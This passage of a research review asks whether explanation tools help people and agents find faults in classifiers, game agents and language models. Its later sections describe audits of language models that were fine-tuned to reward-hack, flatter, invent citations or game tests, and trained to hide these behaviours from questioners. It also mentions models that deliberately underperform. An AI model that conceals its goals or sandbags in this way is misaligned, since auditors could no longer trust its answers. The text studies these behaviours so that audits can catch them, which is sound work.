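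The score is the share of inputs from other predicted classes that switch to class $j$ when the signal is added. A network counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal. Calculating the score requires no explanation, so a developer who already suspects a particular signal can test for it without a heat map, and this is the case in which heat maps worked best. They may still help when the suspected signal is hard to add or remove, as a patient's position is.

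The measurements on untagged X-rays assume that a developer who doesn't know about the signal also has no inputs that contain it, which is often false. The source tags in the horse photographs were in a public dataset, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found them with heat maps before anyone suspected them. The results from participants who received no warning are more direct evidence about developers who don't know about the signal, although these participants were judging unfamiliar models in a survey and had little reason to investigate.

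### Information that people do not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged how the 2022 study measured success. In a simple task with artificial shapes, they used that study's known-signal measure to score a heat map of pure noise. The noise scored 0.965, just below the 1.0 of a perfect map. Random maps scored close to zero on the original study's images, so the meaning of a score depends heavily on the images used.

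They instead trained a second classifier to detect faulty networks from explanations. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and then had to label the other 60 as faulty or sound, where guessing would be right half the time. It was right 72 to 83 percent of the time with heat maps, depending on the signal, and 80 to 89 percent with influential training images. It did better than chance even on images that did not contain the signal.

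So the explanations held information about the fault that people often could not see. But the second classifier had learned from 70 examples of networks with the same fault, so whoever built it already knew what the fault was. A developer facing an unknown shortcut would have no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues show that better tools for reading explanations might be possible, but not that such tools can find a kind of fault nobody has thought of.

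### Finding flipped labels with influence functions

Wrong labels, which heat maps missed, suit influence functions, because these examine the training data directly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this older statistical technique to machine learning. If $z_i$ is a training example with its label, removing it changes the loss on a test case by about

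$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}})^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$$

The two gradients, marked $\nabla_\theta$, describe how the loss on each example changes with the parameters. The matrix $H$ measures the curvature of the average training loss, which is how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Removing a training example therefore has a large effect if the example shifts the parameters in a direction that changes the loss on the test case but has little effect on the average training loss.

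To look for wrong labels, Koh and Liang used each training example as its own test case and estimated how much worse the model would do on it if that example had been left out of training. The estimate tends to be large for a wrong label, because the model has to learn that label from that example alone.

A cheaper method is to check the examples with the highest loss, where the model disagrees most with the label. The two methods can give different orders. Suppose a model predicts $\theta x$, and its loss is half the square of its error $r$. The influence of an example on itself is then

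$$\frac{r_i^2\, x_i^2}{nH}$$

Two examples with the same error have the same loss, but if one has $x = 3$ and the other $x = 1$, the first has nine times the influence. An unusual example can pull the model towards its own wrong label, which keeps its loss low, so sorting examples by loss does not reveal it.

Koh and Liang tested whether estimating each training email's influence on a spam filter helps to find wrong labels. They flipped the labels of a random 10 percent of 4,147 training emails, then simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects any wrong labels. Over 40 repetitions, checking the most influential emails first repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the highest loss or choosing at random. This is strong evidence that influence estimates help, because checking the emails with the highest loss first is already a sensible method and doesn't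 use explanations.

They also planted a fault in data on diabetic patients. Of the 24 children under ten, they removed 20 who had not returned to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Reading the model's weights did not expose the problem, since 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The method clearly located the cause, although the researchers already knew about the error when they began.

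Both experiments used logistic regression, which suits the method's mathematics. In a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the predicted and actual changes in loss still correlated at 0.86. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues briefly tried the method on their network for birds and dogs, and had to check an average of 11 percent of the training set to find a mislabelled image. Checking the images in random order would take about 50 percent, but sorting them by loss might also have worked well.

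The formula is less dependable for groups of examples. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) explain in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group can change the parameters so much that the estimate becomes inaccurate. This matters for debugging because a bug can come from a group of examples, such as a hospital's tagged X-rays.

### Recovering planted triggers

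A fault may also depend on something absent from the developer's data. For *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in ImageNet classifiers, each linking a trigger to a wrong answer. One trojan made the network answer "bullfrog" for any picture with a smiley-face sticker, and another made it answer "cicada" for pictures containing a real fork. The trojans reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test would give little sign of them.

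The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, using pictures that already contained a trigger. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector, which marks sharp outlines and uses no information about the network.

They then tried feature synthesis, which builds new images or patches that push a network towards a chosen answer. It needs no picture of the trigger. If the network has learned to link forks with cicadas, an image designed to produce "cicada" may look like a fork. The researchers judged seven existing methods by how well their images helped people identify the triggers. These methods did better than attribution even though they used less information, but Casper and colleagues say there is much room for improvement.

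Trojans are probably easier to recover than many accidental faults, because networks tend to learn them as unusually strong associations. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) had warned that results from such tests might not transfer to real-world cases. The synthesis methods were also given the wrong answer that the trigger produced. A developer who did not know that "cicada" was the problem would have to search all 1,000 of the network's possible answers and then decide which of the strange images pointed to a fault.

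## Studies of people looking for faults with explanations

People may miss a fault even when an explanation contains everything they need to find it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate unfamiliar classifiers in a survey. Other researchers have set more practical tasks, such as pricing an apartment or deciding whether a model is ready for release. In some of these studies, explanations seemed to make people less critical, while in others most people found the fault.

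### Laypeople with a transparent house-price model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model:

$$\text{price} = \beta_0 + 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet}$$

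Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, and the price is in dollars. Some participants saw this formula and others saw only the model's predictions, which were the same either way. In the first three experiments, the researchers also tested a version with eight features.

The formula is flawed because it ignores how many bedrooms share the bathrooms. It values a 726-square-foot one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $638,000 higher than a 788-square-foot one-bedroom apartment with one bathroom. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment to see who would correct the model.

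In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-feature model's formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people given an eight-feature model with its formula hidden. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. The same happened in a second experiment, which used prices typical of the whole United States. The effect was statistically clear but small. Judging by the test statistics, seeing the formula accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in how far people departed from the model's price in the first experiment, and about 3 percent in the second.

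Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors suspected information overload, in which people who are busy with a model's numbers may not look closely at the apartment. Another possible cause is anchoring. Participants had to guess the model's prediction first, and their guess stayed on the screen while they chose their own price. People who could see the formula made higher, more accurate guesses for the odd apartment, and those guesses may have pulled their own prices up. In a third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made a difference. Either cause could explain this result, since participants had already studied the apartment and the number on the screen was now their own price.

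The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the overload account more directly. Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, yet people who saw the formula still did worse on two apartments with too many bathrooms. About half of the participants were also told, in red text, that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. With this message, seeing the formula no longer made people do worse on the 726-square-foot apartment. They may still have done slightly worse on the even stranger 350-square-foot apartment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

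These results are consistent with information overload but don't prove it. Another possible explanation is that people trust a formula they can read more than a hidden one, and a warning could counteract that trust. The evidence for this is thin. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the hidden eight-feature version, but the second experiment did not replicate this.

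The researchers inferred whether participants had noticed a fault from the distance $|m - u|$ between the model's price $m$ and the participant's own price $u$, and never required them to report one. Someone could notice the extra bathrooms and still give a price close to the model's.

The researchers themselves had found the weakness by reading the formula, which made it easy to see that the model would overvalue bathrooms. They say that this kind of debugging would have been harder with a black box. However, the formula hindered people who were trying to price an apartment.

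### Data scientists who explained the faults away

Mechanical Turk workers are not developers, so their mistakes may not carry over to people who build models. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 people with machine-learning experience at a large technology company. Each received data from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and an explanation tool. Six used a generalised additive model, the readable kind that Caruana and colleagues had applied to pneumonia. Five used SHAP, a post hoc method that divides each prediction among the features:

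$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the model's average output, and $\phi_j$ is the share that SHAP credits to feature $j$ for this particular person.

The researchers built six common problems into the task and asked a question about each.

| Problem | Participants who noticed, of 11 |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
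| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Federal employees recorded under three different names | 1 |

Most participants noticed two of the problems, which they could raise from general knowledge of machine learning without looking at a plot. The other four were faults in the data, and on these participants succeeded 11 times out of a possible 44, or 25 percent. This marking was generous, since the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as success.

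Some participants took the fault in the ages for a real pattern. The researchers had changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP, and reported complete confidence. But the test used the same faulty data, so its agreement with SHAP was no evidence that the pattern was real. On average, participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

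Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw plots with scrambled feature names, which made the least important features look the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw correct plots, but they rated it about as ready for deployment. Few people in any group voiced suspicion. One participant with scrambled plots explained that it made sense for an educated, married, white person to have a high income. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready than not.

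Caruana was one of the researchers, so hostility to additive models is unlikely to explain the poor results. Participants did read the additive model's plots more accurately than SHAP's, and with less mental effort. The study is good evidence that data scientists can misuse these tools. But everyone in both parts of the study had some explanation to look at, so it can't show whether participants would have found more faults without the tools.

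### Practitioners with an interactive tool

Practitioners did better in the study *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022). Each of the 18 participants spent an hour on an image classifier for ten bird species. They read that an intern had built the classifier before leaving, and had to say whether the company could deploy it or needed to improve it first.

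The researchers had planted several bugs through their choice of pictures. Every gila woodpecker in the training data appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did. The pine grosbeaks were males, which are red, so the classifier often mistook the yellow females for goldfinches. Participants could study heat maps, the classifier's errors for each pair of species, and lists of features that the classifier relied on. The lists came from crowd workers' descriptions of what the heat maps highlighted. Participants could also search for a feature such as "cactus" and read an expert's notes on each species.

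Two-thirds of the participants identified bugs. They earned one point for each bug with a suitable repair and half a point for each bug without one. The average score was 3.5 and the highest was 7. Some proposed repairs were very specific, such as treating male and female pine grosbeaks as separate classes. Nobody retrained the classifier to see whether the repairs worked.

People were much less successful at finding shortcuts that had not caused errors. The classifier recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, which worked because the test pictures contained water too. Most participants began with the species that the classifier got wrong, and didn't question its correct answers unless a researcher prompted them or they noticed something odd while investigating an error. Yet developers need inspection most for hidden shortcuts like this one and the factory's lamp.

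The explanations also led to some wrong diagnoses. Some participants settled on a cause after seeing only a few heat maps. Others assumed that any feature the classifier used in a correct answer was sound, and so blamed whatever features it used in its wrong answers.

The scores probably overstate what people would find alone, because the researchers discussed four particular failures with each participant after letting them explore freely. The study also had no group without explanations, so participants might have found some of the bugs from just the pictures and the record of errors. For example, a practitioner could notice that the misclassified grosbeaks were yellow without using a heat map.

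### A game-playing agent that could not see its ship

Olson and colleagues made a better comparison in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, a video game in which the player moves a ship and shoots at approaching aliens. They gave one agent a flaw by masking the part of the screen showing its ship. After extra training, the flawed agent scored almost as well as the other.

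They chose this fault because people couldn't spot it by watching. They had tried others, but an agent that saw only half of the screen stayed in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding. The fault they chose gave explanations a good chance to help, but it is also a realistic kind, since neither the score nor the agent's visible behaviour revealed it.

The explanations were counterfactuals: pictures of the game, altered just enough for the agent to choose a different action. If $z_s$ is the network's compressed description of the real picture and $a'$ is the other action, the method looks for

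$$\min_{z}\ \lVert z - z_s \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that the agent prefers } a' \text{ to every other action}$$

A second network then draws a picture that matches $z$. In the pictures for the faulty agent, the ship never moved, because its position had no effect on the agent's decisions.

Sixty people without expertise in machine learning watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning. They then studied ten explanations for each agent, saw a summary of their own notes, and answered again. Half of them saw the generated pictures, and the other half saw real frames. The researchers selected the real frames from 25 million by looking for the most similar moment at which the agent had acted differently.

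| Explanation | Correct after the video | Correct after the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Similar real frames | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The rise from 57 to 90 percent seems to be due to the generated pictures themselves. People often improve at a second attempt, but those who saw real frames also had one and did no better. One passage of the paper reports that both kinds of explanation helped, which contradicts its own counts. The generated pictures also helped people to say what was wrong. After the video, nobody in that group could identify what the faulty agent was blind to, but 60 percent could after the explanations.

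The task was still easier than real debugging. Participants knew that exactly one agent had a faulty sensor, could compare it with a working one, and chose the fault from four options. The researchers also used a different setting in the picture generator for the faulty agent to make the changes easier to see, which a developer could do only if they already knew which agent was faulty.

### Correcting a text classifier through its explanation

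*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a prototype that lets users edit the explanation itself. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders such as hockey and baseball. For each message, it shows the words that influenced the choice of folder, with more influential words in larger type, and the number of messages in each folder. A user who thinks a word should count for more or less can change its importance directly.

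The classifier estimates the probability of word $w$ in folder $c$ as

$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_v p_{vc} + \sum_v F_{vc}}$$

where $F_{wc}$ is the number of times the word appears in that folder's training messages, and the sums cover every word $v$ that the classifier knows. The starting count $p_{wc}$, usually 1, prevents a probability of zero. When a user makes a word more important, the effect is like adding extra appearances of it.

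Suppose the classifier knows 50 words, and each folder's training messages contain 100 words in total. "Goalie" appears three times in hockey and never in baseball, so its probability is 4/150 in hockey and 1/150 in baseball. If the folders are the same size, a message containing only that word has an 80 percent chance of being about hockey. If the user raises the word's starting count in hockey from 1 to 11, its probability there becomes 14/160, and the message's chance rises to 93 percent. The user gets this result without waiting for more messages about goalies.

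Kulesza and colleagues report that EluciDebug's users understood the classifier 52 percent better than users of a traditional system and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. Some of the gain may have come from the faster way of making corrections, not from the explanations alone. EluciDebug's users could both see and change the important words, whereas users of a traditional system can usually correct it only by labelling more examples.

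Faults are also easier to find in this setting. A user who sees a message about hockey in the baseball folder knows that it is misfiled, and she decides where it belongs. A classifier based on word counts is simple enough for its explanation to describe the actual calculation, so she is unlikely to correct the wrong thing. One of Kulesza and colleagues' principles is that explanations should not overwhelm the user, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors later suspected had happened in their own experiments.

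### Why some people found the faults and others did not

The clearest difference between the studies is whether people had a reason to look for a fault. Olson's participants knew that one agent was broken, EluciDebug's users wanted to correct mistakes, and the bird classifier's testers had to decide whether it needed improvement. People pricing apartments had no such reason. The census participants answered questions about the faulty features, but the questions didn't reveal that the features were faulty.

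These studies also differ in many other ways, so experiments that varied people's expectations within a single study are better evidence. The red message about bathrooms greatly reduced the harm from the transparent formula. In Adebayo and colleagues' second survey, a warning lowered the faulty model's median rating only among people given concept-based explanations. A warning therefore seems to help most when it or the explanation points to something people can recognise as a fault.

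Expertise doesn't explain why people found faults in some studies and missed them in others. Non-experts found the blind agent, while data scientists accepted the jump at age 38. Within studies, though, experience helped somewhat. More experienced people in the census survey were less likely to trust scrambled plots, and people who had worked on image models generally found more of the bird classifier's bugs. Yet three of the seven most experienced participants in the bird study found fewer than two bugs, mostly because they didn't want to look for them by examining the model's features. Balayn and colleagues left these three out of their charts.

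Interactive tools don't guarantee success either. The 11 data scientists could run any analysis they liked, whereas Olson's participants looked at a fixed set of pictures. Only half of the bird classifier's testers used its search function. Some evidence does favour interaction, though. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 user study, led by Amitai, of ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people ask to see particular behaviour by an agent. Being able to ask repeated questions made participants better at identifying faulty behaviour.

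The choice of measure can also change the conclusion, so confidence in an explanation or skill at predicting a model can't safely replace a count of the faults people find. All 60 of Olson's participants said the explanations were useful, including the 30 who saw real frames and did no better with them. In the apartment experiments, the people best at predicting the model's output were among those least likely to correct its large mistake.

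### Testing explanations on language models instead of people

These five groups asked people to work with a regression formula, models of census data, an image classifier, a game-playing agent and a word-counting classifier. None of these was a language model, and all are much simpler than a current chatbot. In a later study, from 2025, Towers and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation for an agent that plays Pac-Man. Rachum and colleagues, who cite that study, note that such comparisons have asked people to predict or identify something, not to repair the agent.

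Rachum and colleagues propose measuring repairs, with a language model in place of the human developer. A coding agent would receive a faulty game-playing or control agent and one explanation tool, which it could use repeatedly within a budget. One planned fault is a temperature sensor in a data centre that reads 5°C too high. The score would be the performance of the repaired agent. For comparison, a second coding agent would work without any explanation tool, and a third would receive a description of the fault. Neither the census study nor the bird study included a comparison without an explanation tool. Rachum and colleagues have so far published only the design.

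They chose a language model because it is far cheaper and faster to test than human developers, but accept that the results may not carry over to people. They cite one study in which language models reached the same conclusions as people about the quality of explanations, and another that warns that the models don't always reproduce the range of human behaviour. They also argue that the results would be useful even without carrying over to people, because coding agents may take over more of the debugging that engineers do now.

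## Experiments with hidden behaviours planted in language models

Unlike an image classifier or a game-playing agent, a language model can answer questions about its own behaviour. Suppose a model advises people on used cars, and a training fault makes it recommend any red car. If a tester asks for its reasons, it might mention the colour, give no reason, or confidently cite mileage. A white-box tool that points to the colour helps only in the last two cases, because in the first the tester could have learned the same thing by asking.

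Zhong and colleagues warned that a tool can get credit for finding something that testers could have found by asking the model better questions, a problem they call the elicitation confounder. A white-box tool therefore has to beat the best that testers can do by talking to the model.

To make this comparison, researchers plant a behaviour in an existing language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. They then ask an investigator to find the behaviour, a task they call an audit.

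### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up an audit as a game for human teams. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means seeking a high score in training by means its developers did not intend, and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

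The game shows that people can find a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed. The same people also can't play again, because they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore gave the game to an AI agent, which can start afresh any number of times. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and often failed because it settled on an early hypothesis and stopped looking for others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

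Anthropic found that both using interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the game. In one example, an interpretability tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this. This is good evidence that access to a model's internals can help an agent decide what to test, but it comes from a single model. Anthropic also used the same game to develop the agent, which may have raised its score.

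Questioning a model is sometimes not enough to uncover its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which investigators with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Pando: rules hidden in 720 small models

Zhong and colleagues built a set of models called Pando to find out when a white-box tool works better than asking the model. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each copy learned a rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. The model reads ten named fields, such as brand, colour and horsepower, but its rule uses only one to four of them. The rules are decision trees. For example, a model with a two-field rule might approve a red car if it has over 150 horsepower and a blue car if it has less. The researchers kept only copies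 that followed their rule on more than 95 percent of new cases.

They also controlled what the copies said about themselves. A third learned to follow each answer with the true reason. Another third learned to give a false reason, based on fields that the rule does not use. The rest learned to answer only yes or no.

An investigating agent then saw a copy's answers to ten randomly chosen cases, usually with the output of one tool for the same cases. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule from this information, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict the copy's answers to 90 other cases. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

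| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

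Relevance patching and the plain gradient are gradient-based attribution methods, which score how strongly each field affects the answer. The logit lens translates the internal values at a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Circuit tracing maps how internal features affect one another as the model produces its answer.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they gave a false explanation or none, the gradient-based methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. The other white-box methods gave no reliable benefit in any of the three groups.

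The margin of error on each figure is about 2 points, so the gains are modest. A simple program with no access to the models' internals did nearly as well. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten answers and predicted each new case by a vote among them. It was 77.1 percent accurate for models with no explanation and 78.5 percent for models with a false one. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a decision tree, but its results suggest that part of what the gradients added was already in the ten answers and that GPT-5.1 had failed to extract it.

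Gradients were more useful for showing which fields a model relied on. Zhong and colleagues scored each proposed rule out of 100 for how well it named the right fields. For models that gave no explanation, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4. For rules that used four fields, the score rose from 34.0 to 56.7, but accuracy rose only from 57.2 to 60.8 percent. Ten answers are too few to work out every threshold in such a rule. Still, a developer who learns that her car model uses colour has found the fault, even if she can't yet predict every answer.

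The gains also shrank as the agent saw more answers. With only three, relevance patching added about 10 points of accuracy for models that gave a false explanation or none. This fits the bound that Zhong and colleagues proved, since access to a model's internals can add only what the agent has not already learned from its questions.

### Why gradients helped and features did not

Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in 80 of the car-buying models. They took the importance score that each tool gave to each field and asked what explained its variation. If $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a set of factors explains, the contribution of the rule is

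$$\Delta R^2_{\text{rule}} = R^2(\text{field, value, in rule}) - R^2(\text{field, value})$$

Here "field" identifies the field, "value" is what it contains, and "in rule" is whether the model's rule uses it. The contribution of the rule was 0.56 for relevance patching and 0.19 for the plain gradient, but no more than 0.023 for the logit lens or any version of the sparse autoencoder. For the logit lens, 47 percent of the variation depended on which field it was.

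The researchers conclude that gradients show what affects the model's decision, while the other methods mostly show what information was in the prompt. If a prompt describes a red car with 80,000 miles on it, the model's internal values will represent both facts, so a tool that lists what the model represents will list both, whichever one determines the answer. A gradient measures how much the answer would change if a field changed slightly, which is closer to what a developer wants to know.

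They also let a coding agent try to improve the investigation. Over about 25 hours, it tested 78 variants, many of them with autoencoder features, but found no new kind of useful signal. The best variant was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching, a difference mostly within the margin of error.

Zhong and colleagues' training method may have put some tools at a disadvantage. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 of the Pando models that had learned only to answer yes or no. The quality of their ordinary conversation had fallen to 86 percent of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. They retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The more general ability a model regained, the more the logit lens improved at recovering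 its rule. This is only a correlation, but damage from the fine-tuning may partly explain the logit lens's poor result in Pando.

### AuditBench: 14 behaviours in a larger model

The Pando rules are simple, and each model makes only one kind of decision. *AuditBench* is closer to a real audit, because the investigator doesn't know what sort of behaviour to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger open model from Meta. One version flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third writes code that passes particular tests without solving the problem.

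The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on conversations that demonstrated it, and in others by training them on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version showed a model example replies that did not disclose the behaviour. The stricter version also penalised replies that did, and it worked better. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

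The investigator was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always question the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times with each configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with questions alone and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, a black-box tool in which a helper model wrote many varied passages for the audited model to continue. With two similar tools, which also used a helper model, it succeeded in 53.2 and 51.6 percent. When the agent used the same three techniques without a helper, it did no better than with questions alone. The gain therefore came from the number and variety of the prompts as much as from the techniques.

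The five white-box tools helped with only one group of models, as this table of their average effect shows:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Change in success rate with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| From conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| From documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| From conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

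The four groups are equal in size, so the average effect across all 56 models is close to zero.

Some individual results were clearly better than this average. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user mentioned specific legislation. In the group that learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with questions alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. With two of the black-box tools, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs each.

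The best black-box tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned from documents, but this result may not carry over to accidental faults. Those models had been trained on thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour, and asking them to continue a text can bring such descriptions back. Training data doesn't usually describe accidental faults. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter concealment training, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

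### From a tool's output to a correct guess

Some tools produced good evidence that did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The simplest explanation is that the agent often did not use its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper model, the agent never used it.

Tools could also distract the agent. One black-box tool supplied summaries of another program's earlier conversations with the model. Agents that read them asked about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. A white-box tool that steered the model's internal numerical values towards "honesty" did more harm. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

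The third reason is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour in the first place. For the model that writes code to pass particular tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming-competition problems. This was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check whether the model's solutions really worked.

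People had similar trouble with explanations of simpler models. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study looked at plots of faulty data and explained the faults away. An agent that uses a sparse autoencoder has a further problem, because it sees only a short label for each feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that an autoencoder usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far too many for people to label by hand. Language models therefore write the labels and score how well they fit. A label may be misleading because the feature has no coherent meaning, or because the labelling model missed a clear one. Either could cause an agent to fail with an autoencoder.

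A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model by current standards, might make better use of the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. But a stronger agent would also ask better questions, so the advantage of a white-box tool could shrink even as the agent became better at using it.

Another approach is to make the model describe its own behaviour more truthfully. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned. With it, the agent identified 59 percent of the AuditBench behaviours, compared with 53 percent for the next-best method and 44 percent for the best white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for their own best tool, so the add-on's lead over black-box methods may be very small.

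### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent is told to find it. The benchmark therefore can't show how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Sheshadri and colleagues also left the quirks of the original model, Llama, in place, so an agent that found a real fault in Llama would get no credit for it.

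A bigger question is whether tools that find planted behaviours would also find accidental ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in models' answers to real users' prompts. An AI agent then edited each prompt in several ways to find out what caused the behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that returns a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The misleading names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the error. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

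The researchers tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could predict the results of these experiments. They showed it a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions, Opus could also use one of three tools that read the studied model's internal values: a sparse autoencoder, or one of two tools that describe those values in ordinary language. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, so a weak investigator is unlikely to be the reason.

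Karvonen and colleagues suggest that, for many planted behaviours, narrow fine-tuning tends to leave a trace in a model's internal values even when the prompt has nothing to do with the behaviour. An investigator can therefore look for a concept that is active but absent from the prompt. In a natural case, the cause is usually already in the prompt. The tools showed the concepts "parameter names" and "range of values", but not that one led to the other. The output of one tool included an explicit cause for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

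This weakens an argument that Zhong and colleagues make for Pando. They say that their models are an easy case, so tools that fail on them are unlikely to succeed on harder ones. The argument holds if planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, as Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest. It is weaker if fine-tuning also damages the models in ways that hide the fault from some tools, as Wang and her co-authors found for the logit lens.

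The test by Karvonen and colleagues also has limits. Opus could read the models' internal values but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test also covers only behaviours whose cause someone can remove by editing the prompt, and a developer does not need a white-box tool for those. She would want one most when no such edit exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

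Supporters of these tools might also reply that the tools are meant to suggest causes, not to predict the effects of edits. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In all four, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

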